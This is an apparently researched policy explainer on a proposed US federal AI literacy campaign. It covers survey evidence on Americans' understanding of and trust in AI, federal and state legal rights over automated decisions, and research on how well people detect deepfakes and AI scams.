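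According to *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026), an explainer from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, a breach also violates the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The offence has no minimum value, and even a "like" on social media can be enough.

Enforcement is much weaker than the rule. GAO can declare spending illegal, but it cannot fine an agency or take an advertisement off the air, and it can be slow. In *Department of Homeland Security* (May 2026), GAO found that the department had violated a different spending ban and the Antideficiency Act by creating a Disinformation Governance Board, which the department had closed in 2022.

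A dispute in autumn 2026 tested the ban on partisan material, after the government paid for advertisements featuring President Trump shortly before the midterm elections. The advertisements disclosed who had paid, so concealment was not the main issue. *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* (Gore, Farley and Robertson, 2026) reported that some legal experts considered them political messages that may violate the ban. The White House compared them with advertisements from earlier administrations. A spokesperson called them "educational" and said they were not political because Trump was not on the ballot, according to *TV ad "Paid for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

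By late November two federal courts had cases about the advertisements, and Trump had said that he and his political action committee would pay for future ones. Bauer (2026), who was White House counsel under President Obama, argued in *The Illegality of Trump’s Taxpayer-Funded “Public Service Announcements”* that the advertisements were illegal but that any consequences would probably depend on Congress.

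The AI bill has no rule about who may appear in the campaign. If Commerce put a president or Secretary in an advertisement about AI literacy, especially near an election, it could expect the same argument.

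## What do Americans understand about AI, and would teaching them raise their trust?

In their January release, Barragán and Obernolte justified the campaign by saying that AI is now part of everyday life "but public understanding and trust have not kept pace". They are roughly right about both. Most Americans can't say how a chatbot produces an answer, and far more are worried about AI than excited by it. But the two survey figures in the release measure neither understanding nor trust, and there is little reason to expect that teaching people about AI would make them trust it more.

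### The sponsors' two figures

The sponsors first cite the finding that only 13 percent of adults feel they have much control over how AI is used in their lives. The figure comes from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, using a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Thirteen percent said they had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of control, 30 percent said they had some, and 57 percent said they had not too much or none.

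Pew asked how much control people had in *whether* AI is used in their lives, but the sponsors wrote *how* in their release. A patient may have no say in whether a hospital uses AI to read scans but may still be able to ask for a doctor to check the result. In a separate Pew question about how AI is used, 61 percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent in 2024.

Neither answer is good evidence of how well people understand AI. Someone who knows exactly how an insurer's software scores claims may rightly feel powerless over it. In Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025), few AI experts felt they had much control either. If expertise doesn't give people a sense of control, a public information campaign probably won't give them much of one. The campaign's material on legal rights has the best chance of helping, because it could point people to choices they already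 have.

The other figure is that one in five workers use AI in some part of their job. The release gives no source, but the number matches Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*. Pew surveyed 5,010 workers from 2 to 8 September 2025, and 21 percent said they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 percent about a year earlier. Another 65 percent said they didn't use it much or at all.

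The sponsors add that many workers get little guidance or training. That may well be true, but Pew's figure covers only whether workers use AI, not how well they understand it. The workers who use AI most also may not be the ones who most need help from Commerce. Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) that people in computer-based jobs with a lot of AI use tend to have more education, more transferable skills and more savings.

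Workplace figures also depend heavily on wording and go out of date quickly. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, puts daily professional use at 15 percent in April 2025 and 23 percent that November. The share who never used AI professionally fell from 58 to 45 percent over the same period, so with this wording, most people were using it at least occasionally by November.

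### What people have heard and what they know

In the June 2025 survey, 95 percent of adults had heard at least a little about AI, and 47 percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. Among adults under 30, 62 percent had heard a lot, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and older.

The campaign's first aim is to tell people how common AI is, which some still seem to underestimate. In the same survey, 38 percent thought they interacted with AI less often than several times a week. Some of them probably use route planning or predictive text every day without counting it as AI. Both are on the bill's list of topics.

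People who have heard of AI may not understand it, and they are poor judges of whether they do. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 people in autumn 2025, and most said they had a basic understanding or working knowledge of AI. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026), a study in which teachers rated their own skills on 15 statements and answered 25 test questions, found that their self-ratings did not match their test scores.

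Tests are therefore better evidence, but there are few national ones. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran one of the more useful ones in August 2025, polling 2,301 adults, and published the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analyzed the answers to four questions.

| Question | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | 86% | Play video games or control robots (5% each) |
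| How does AI learn to write? | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules (33%) |
| What happens when a chatbot replies? | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%) |
| What does "hallucination" mean? | 51% | The AI creates images in its mind (21%) |

On the third question, the answer Mishra counts as correct is that the system guesses which words should come next. People did barely better than the 25 percent expected from choosing at random among the four answers. But most people shared the wrong idea that a chatbot works like a reference library, and weren't answering at random. Mishra argues that this idea leads them to trust a chatbot's answers more than they should. That seems plausible, because someone who believes a chatbot has looked up a drug dose has less reason to check it.

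The question is a little harsh, since many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, and people can use them sensibly without knowing how they pick words. The hallucination question is closer to the bill's idea of AI consumer literacy, because it tests whether people know that AI makes things up, and about half do.

Using AI doesn't seem to close the knowledge gap. Regular users did no better than everyone else when asked how a chatbot replies (27 percent correct), and slightly worse than non-users when asked about hallucination (49 percent against 52), although they did better when asked how AI learns. A larger survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 had similar results. "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge," said the researcher Ognyanova in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.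 The participants were not a random sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for adults in general.

This supports the sponsors better than either figure they chose. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, according to a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults use them daily. If people mostly gain confidence from using these tools, then understanding is falling behind.

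A test of AI knowledge can go out of date. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) examined an existing test in which one item suggested that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another that humans are better at understanding irony. Someone who had kept up with the technology could have lost marks on both.

### How Americans feel about AI now

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 that used random samples. In every survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap varied with the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent expected it to do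 more good than harm.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Majorities in both parties said "too quickly", including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, and since 2022 it has also asked how much people have heard about AI. The 2026 figures below come from Roser's comparison, and the rest come from Kennedy and colleagues.

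| Year | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | – | 52% | 9% |

*The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) links growing familiarity with AI to growing hostility toward it. The table only partly supports this. Concern jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, but then stayed level even as the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by another 14 points. Young adults may be an exception. They have heard the most about AI, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern is rising, particularly over jobs.

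People can be concerned about AI without distrusting it. Someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes and still worry that AI will put their daughter out of work. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked more than 10,000 people directly about trust between April and August 2025. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe, and half did not trust it to be helpful. People who called it unsafe mainly cited inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation.

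These complaints don't stem from a misunderstanding of AI. A campaign that followed the bill would confirm the first two by teaching people about AI's limitations and about scams.

Trust also varies a good deal with the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable. Yet people were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative jobs if a human reviewed the work. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. In the 2025 Pew survey, 74 percent saw at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, but 73 percent wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. A campaign to raise trust in AI as a whole would address a general attitude that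 many people don't have.

### Would people who knew more trust AI more?

Most people assume that those who know more about AI want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed 301 people online, and 64 percent predicted this. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

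Their own seven studies mostly found the reverse. The first study measured literacy with an index of AI skills in each country, and the others used a multiple-choice test of either 25 or 17 questions.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Result where AI literacy was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favorable statements about AI | Lower |
| 2 | 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for four assignments | Lower |
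| 3 | 401 adults online | Use of AI tools over six months | Lower |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human, five tasks | Lower |
| 5 | 1,000 adults online | Interest in AI products | Slightly lower |
| 6 | 1,099 adults online | Preference for AI over a human, 26 tasks | Lower, but less so for objective tasks |
| 7 | 1,006 adults online | Preference for AI over a human, ten tasks | Lower for "human" tasks, higher for others |

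The effects are moderate. The students rated their willingness on a five-point scale, from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students who got ten more test questions right rated their willingness about half a point lower.

The researchers think this happens because AI seems like magic to people who don't know how it works. If a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may feel that it has a sense of humor and be awed, while someone who knows about pattern matching sees a clever calculation. In the seventh study, the researchers tested this explanation by giving one group tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humor, and another group tasks that don't. For the second kind of task, where AI seems less magical to begin with, it was the people who knew more who preferred AI.

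The more literate participants also rated AI as more capable and feared its effect on humanity less, but they were less eager to use it. This evidence suggests that knowledge reduces both fear and enthusiasm. Whether that counts as more or less trust depends on the survey questions.

These studies have two weaknesses for predicting the campaign's effect. First, the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI. They compared people who already differed, and whatever led some of them to learn about AI may also have shaped their willingness to use it. Second, willingness to use AI isn't the same as trust. Only the study of countries included a trust question, on whether people trust companies that use AI as much as other companies. Agreement was lower in countries with more AI skills, but the skills index counts things like AI job titles and programming activity, so it reflects the size of a country's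 technology workforce more than what an ordinary person there knows.

The team has in effect repeated its finding several times, with different tests and samples. Other evidence is mixed. Schumann's *Survey Highlights Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence* reports that among nearly 4,800 people surveyed in autumn 2024, those with more income and education knew more about AI and were more likely to use and trust it. Civiqs likewise found that the most frequent users had very positive opinions of it. Neither result isolates the effect of knowledge, because richer people may have jobs in which AI helps them, and people who like a product use it more. In the Searchlight data, regular users knew roughly as little about AI as everyone else, which doesn't quite fit either set of findings.

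Gallup's international polling is similarly mixed. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). That counts against the idea that exposure alone brings trust, but rich and poor countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of teaching.

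A proper test would teach a randomly chosen half of a group about AI and then compare the two halves' trust in it, preferably some months later. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned about language models by acting out how developers train one. The researchers asked about trust right after the lesson and told people to answer based on their experience in the study. Those answers reflect the chatbot people had just been talking to as much as AI in general, and they can't show whether any change in trust lasts.

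Good teaching would most likely raise some people's trust in AI and lower others'. A person who thinks a chatbot retrieves verified facts should come to trust its legal citations less. Someone who thinks it follows a prewritten script, as 21 percent did in the Searchlight poll, may find that it can do more than they thought. Average trust might hardly change, even though both people would be making better decisions.

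### Informing or persuading?

This matters because some of the bill's backers want the campaign to get more people using AI. FedScoop reported that Mike Rounds, the Republican co-sponsor of the Senate companion, called consumer literacy "a critical piece" of keeping the United States ahead in AI development and adoption. ITIF made a similar case in its endorsement. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, mentioned both taking advantage of AI tools and staying alert to scams.

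Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may make it less appealing, which is a problem if the campaign's aim is adoption. A company could respond by marketing AI as magical. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary of their article, notes that this may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. A public campaign that took this approach would work against its own definition of literacy.

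ITIF could fairly reply that adoption and understanding don't have to conflict. The more literate people in the seventh study preferred AI for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, which include a lot of ordinary office work. A campaign that steered people towards those uses and away from unsuitable ones could serve both aims, even if total use did not rise. It would need to offer more than tips on using the tools. Commentary in a Quinnipiac University Poll release (2025) called for teaching people how AI works as well as how to use it, partly because 37 percent of adults were already using it to research topics that interested them.

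A different objection is that the public doesn't mainly need teaching. Roser concludes that if the AI industry wants people's trust, it will have to take their concerns much more seriously than it has. In a CNN poll in June 2026, 69 percent of Americans trusted the companies developing AI only a little or not at all, according to Good Morning America. An education campaign can't make those companies more trustworthy, and if people have good reasons for distrust, talking them out of it would harm them. The sponsors' best answer is that the campaign isn't meant to replace rules. Obernolte has proposed rules separately, in the FRONTIER Act, and people need to know how to handle the AI products already on their phones whatever Congress does about the companies.

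One could also argue that Commerce is the wrong department to teach the public about AI. Its job is to promote American business, and it wants the AI industry to grow. In May 2025, days after senators introduced the companion bill, House Republicans proposed giving the department $500 million for a modernization programme that included deploying commercial AI in federal computer systems. These interests might make it hard for the department to tell people that a product isn't worth using.

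In Commerce's defense, the bill would not let it run a purely promotional campaign, and its standards agency, NIST, has expertise in testing AI. Any other department would have its own interests too. But a Secretary who wanted to promote AI could cover every required topic and still give most of the airtime to its benefits.

A government sales pitch for AI would probably not work well. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent said neither party could be trusted to handle it well. Practical advice is easier for a distrustful audience to accept, because people can check it themselves. Someone who distrusts the Commerce Department can still ask a chatbot for its sources and see whether they exist.

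## Which legal rights could the campaign tell people about?

Americans already have quite a few rights when a company uses AI to make decisions about them or sell them something. Most of these rights come from laws that Congress passed decades before chatbots, and no single agency is in charge of them. The bill would require the Commerce Department to help people learn about these rights.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the only one of the main federal laws that Congress wrote with AI in mind. The others apply to AI because they regulate what a company does, whatever tools it uses. For example, a lender that has to explain a refusal must do so whether a loan officer or software made the decision.

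| Situation | Main federal law | Who enforces it | Can the person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Federal Trade Commission (FTC), bank regulators | Yes |
| Error in a credit or background report | Fair Credit Reporting Act | CFPB, FTC, bank regulators, states | Yes |
| Discrimination in hiring | Civil Rights Act and laws on age and disability | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Yes, normally after filing a charge |
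| Discrimination in housing | Fair Housing Act | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), Justice Department | Yes |
| AI-voiced robocall | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Federal Communications Commission (FCC), states | Yes |
| Intimate deepfake | TAKE IT DOWN Act | FTC for platforms, Justice Department for people who post | No |
| Deceptive AI product | FTC Act | FTC | No |

Commerce enforces none of these laws.

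### Refusals, errors and discrimination

A lender that refuses an application must normally tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. It must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must give the reasons within 30 days of the request, according to the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender can't simply answer that the applicant's score was too low. "Too much debt for your income" would be specific enough, if it were the real reason.

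In a 2022 circular, the CFPB applied this rule to AI. Lenders could not excuse noncompliance by arguing that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a 2023 circular on the sample forms lenders use for refusals, which is listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025).

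Commerce could not cite either circular as current guidance. Applicants still have the right, because the circulars only explained a regulation that remains in force. But applicants have lost a plain official statement, well suited to the campaign, that complex software is not exempt.

If a lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the reporting company usually has 30 days to investigate. The duty to notify people also covers insurance and employment decisions, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication. An employer must give an applicant a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it. These rights matter for automated decisions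 because even a very good model will get the answer wrong if someone gives it another person's criminal record. The CFPB has also withdrawn guidance on how to investigate disputed information, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, but the duty to investigate remains.

Discrimination is harder to explain accurately because federal policy is changing. The law distinguishes between treating someone worse because of a trait such as race and using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others without a good enough justification. The second, which lawyers call "disparate impact", is especially relevant to algorithms because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

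An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In 2026 the CFPB removed it from Regulation B, where it had been since 1977. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover unintentional effects. Rejected applicants can sue lenders directly, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), so they may still try to persuade a court that the law covers such effects. The change did not alter the Fair Housing Act or state laws, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

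Congress wrote job applicants' right to bring disparate-impact claims into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an executive order can't remove it. A rejected applicant usually has 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, depending on the state, and may later sue even if the agency does nothing. People have one year to file a housing discrimination complaint with HUD or two years to sue. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025, and HUD withdrew several fair-housing guidance documents later that year. Commerce would have to check that any older document from either agency is still in effect before linking to it.

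A bigger obstacle is that people rarely know they have a claim. Someone who never hears back about a job probably can't tell that software ranked them, let alone how it ranked the other applicants.

### Deepfakes, robocalls and false claims

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is much easier to explain. Since May 2025 it has been a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to give people a way to request removal. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies it knows of (FTC, 2026).

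A removal request must identify the image, state that the person shown did not consent to its publication, and include a signature and contact details. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a number so that victims can track it. If the platform does not act within 48 hours, the victim can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, according to FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The removal duty applies broadly to websites and apps where users post content, and a platform that breaks it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

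In the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act, James Strahler received 15 years in prison. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that his crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting a single deepfake. The Act's maximum for publishing an image of an adult is two years.

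Commerce would need to make the TAKE IT DOWN Act's limits clear. The Act doesn't let victims sue a platform that ignores their requests, and a slightly altered copy may require a new request. It also covers only intimate images, so someone who finds a fake video of herself recommending an investment scheme can't use the 48-hour rule to get it removed.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts robocalls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC ruled in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. Callers generally need consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone. People can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act, although it is hard to argue that a cloned voice isn't artificial. The main difficulty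 is finding the caller, who may be abroad and using a false number.

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, including false claims about AI products. The FTC used the Act against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. In December 2025, however, the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. An unhappy customer can report a company to the FTC but can't make the agency take the case or sue under the FTC Act, though state consumer laws often allow a lawsuit.

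### How the answer varies by state

State laws add to these federal rights, sometimes considerably. In Illinois, employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and they must notify people when they use it in decisions such as hiring. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website. It keeps the disparate-impact approach that federal agencies are abandoning, and its notice requirement helps people learn that AI was involved.

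California's law on companion chatbots took effect on the same day. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Connecticut's newest law has required employers since 1 October 2026 to disclose in their official layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

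Colorado will have laws on both automated decisions and chatbots from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the state's Chatbot Safety Act will require operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and avoid presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. A parent worried about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot would need a different answer in Colorado than in a state with no such law.

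### One refused loan in two states

Suppose Ana applies online for a personal loan of $10,000 in mid-January 2027. The lender is a large company, and its software refuses her within a minute, with no human involved. Wherever she lives, an accurate campaign page could begin with the same advice:

The lender must give you its specific reasons or tell you how to get them. If it used a credit report, you can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If you think the lender discriminated against you, you can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or sue.

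If Ana lives in Colorado, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives her several more rights. The page could continue:

Within 30 days, the lender must also explain what part its software played and how to find out which kinds of data it used. You can ask how to correct wrong data about you, but this right doesn't cover scores or predictions. You can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision, though the lender can refuse if a review isn't commercially reasonable. You can't sue under this state law, but you can complain to the Colorado attorney general.

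The lender can put all this in the same letter as its federal notice if the letter also meets Colorado's requirements. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells Ana it is doing so. The law doesn't define "commercially reasonable", a phrase that could decide whether she gets a review.

California seems to offer more. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), its new rules cover lending and, from 1 January 2027, will generally require businesses to let people either opt out of a fully automated decision or appeal to a human. The rules apply only above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. Ana's refusal would meet both conditions.

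However, the privacy law behind those rules exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protects much of what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan. Colorado's law reaches data that California's rules exempt, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out. An accurate page for California would have to be more discouraging:

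> California has rules on automated decisions, but they probably don't cover the information in your loan application. You can ask for a person to review the refusal, but the lender probably doesn't have to agree. You can also complain to the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation.

Someone at Commerce who read only the list of subjects in California's rules would get this wrong.

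The Colorado page would be wrong for anyone refused a loan before 1 January 2027, because the law applies only to decisions made from that date. The attorney general's detailed rules were still a draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies would see the final version only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", so it probably would not act on a single late letter to Ana.

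Enforcement will also be limited. The state legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time. If a company can fix a violation, it normally has 60 days to do so before the attorney general may sue.

### What federal preemption would change

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. President Trump can't preempt state laws by executive order alone. Congress would have to pass a law, or a court would have to find that a state law conflicts with existing federal law. Courts can also strike down state laws that violate the Constitution.

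In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 the task force joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's earlier AI law, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A few weeks later Colorado replaced that law with the narrower one, probably in response to such pressure, as Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests. The earlier law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, and the new one doesn't. Federal pressure may therefore have led Colorado to drop a protection before it took effect. The xAI case could also delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

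If Congress overrides state laws, the effect on people like Ana will depend on the wording. A law that only stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, as Obernolte's June draft would, should leave most of her Colorado rights intact, because they concern how a lender uses the software. A ban on state rules for automated decisions would remove the Colorado passage from her page and leave only the federal one. She could still demand reasons for the refusal, but state law would no longer entitle her to an account of the software's role or let her ask for human review.

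State laws that don't single out AI, including general bans on fraud and discrimination, would be more likely to survive federal preemption. Many states still recognize disparate impact under their discrimination laws, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Preemption would not affect the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it is a federal law.

The same December 2025 order told the Secretary of Commerce to identify state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, including ones for the task force to challenge. Under the awareness bill, the Secretary could end up telling people in Colorado about a right while recommending that the Justice Department challenge the state law that creates it.

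### What Commerce could realistically publish

Commerce would have to choose between general materials and detailed ones that would be hard to keep accurate. A line such as "You may have additional rights, depending on your state" will stay true for years but doesn't help Ana much. The two state pages above would help her, but Commerce would need dozens more like them and someone to watch every legislature and court.

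Even people who follow AI law for a living can miss changes to it. On 8 June 2026, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) told readers that they would soon be able to appeal decisions made by AI, but Colorado had repealed that law on 14 May. The campaign could have made the same mistake while meeting the bill's requirement to update its materials once a year. A page that was correct in January 2026 would have listed the same rights as starting on 30 June, and it could have stayed online unchanged until the following January.

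A page from Commerce can't bind a lender, a court or another agency, so if it gave Ana the wrong deadline, she could lose her claim. The department would need help from the federal agencies that enforce these laws, but none of them is on the bill's list of officials to consult.

Under the bill, Commerce only has to "facilitate access to" information about rights, so it could publish a short, dated guide to the federal laws and link to the enforcing agencies and state attorneys general for the rest. The guide could focus on steps people can take in any state, such as keeping the refusal letter, asking for the reasons in writing, checking the report used in the decision, and noting the date, since most of these rights have a deadline.

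## Can people be taught to spot AI-made media and resist AI scams?

Legal rights mostly help people after they have been harmed. The bill would also have Commerce try to prevent harm by teaching people to tell human-made media from AI-made media and by "inoculating" older people and other vulnerable groups against AI scams. Teaching people to resist scams looks much more achievable than teaching them to spot AI-made media. People can learn to spot the flaws of a particular image generator, but those flaws change, and in ordinary life nobody tells them which generator to look out for. To resist scams, they can learn habits that work however good the fake is, such as calling a relative back before sending money.

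### How well people do without help

In a typical experiment, participants see or hear a mix of real and AI-made items, usually half of each, and label each one as real or AI-made. Guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was 52 percent for text, 53 percent for images, 57 percent for video and 62 percent for audio. The overall average was about 56 percent, with a margin of error that included 50 percent.

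Those papers tested generators that are now several years old, but more recent results are not dramatically different. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues showed 110 people 80 short videos from two older collections of deepfakes. Participants got 63 percent right on one collection and 60 percent on the other, and their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants also beat chance on video, but they recognized real videos more reliably than deepfakes and were equally confident about both.

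For phone scams, the ability to detect fake voices matters most. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) reported that listeners identified an AI-generated voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. When they heard a clone next to a recording of the real speaker, they thought the two were the same person about 80 percent of the time. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people could tell real faces and voices from AI-generated ones better than chance, but that skill at one didn't carry over to the other. A campaign that taught people to examine photographs would therefore probably not help them recognize an AI-generated voice on the phone.

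Experience seems to make a big difference only with text. In a 2025 experiment by Russell and colleagues, five people who often used chatbots for writing judged whether 300 articles were AI-written, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. But five heavy users are a poor guide to the general public, and the chatbots whose writing they judged are no longer current.

Laboratory studies probably overstate how well people can spot fakes. Participants know that some items are fake, have time to think and have nothing to lose. Someone who answers a call from what sounds like a sobbing relative has none of these advantages. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that research on scams and research on fake audio have largely developed separately, so there is little evidence on how well people judge a synthetic voice when the caller is also pressing them to hurry.

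### Does training help?

Training helps people spot AI-made faces in the laboratory. The best recent evidence is *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tested 524 people on photographs of real faces and faces from one of five generators. Roughly half the participants got a general lesson on all five generators, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The rest got a shorter lesson on the one generator whose faces they would see. The table gives their accuracy on single images.

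| Generator | General lesson, before and after | Matching lesson, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57%, 68% | 58%, 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65%, 72% | 65%, 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73%, 77% | 70%, 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88%, 81% | 89%, 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75%, 76% | 82%, 94% |

Faces from the newer generators were easier to catch. Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 tended to produce faces that looked too perfect, which people notice without help. StyleGAN3's mistakes included tiny diamond patterns in the skin that are visible only under magnification. This doesn't mean that fakes in general are getting easier to spot, because the researchers used unedited images, while a scammer can ask for a plainer face, pick the best of many or add some blur. The GPT-5 images also date from 2025, so the percentages are already out of date.

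The matching lesson worked well, but it depends on knowing where a suspicious picture came from, and people outside a laboratory don't know that. Commerce would have to teach something closer to the general lesson, which didn't help people judge GPT-5 images and made them worse at judging the Stable Diffusion set.

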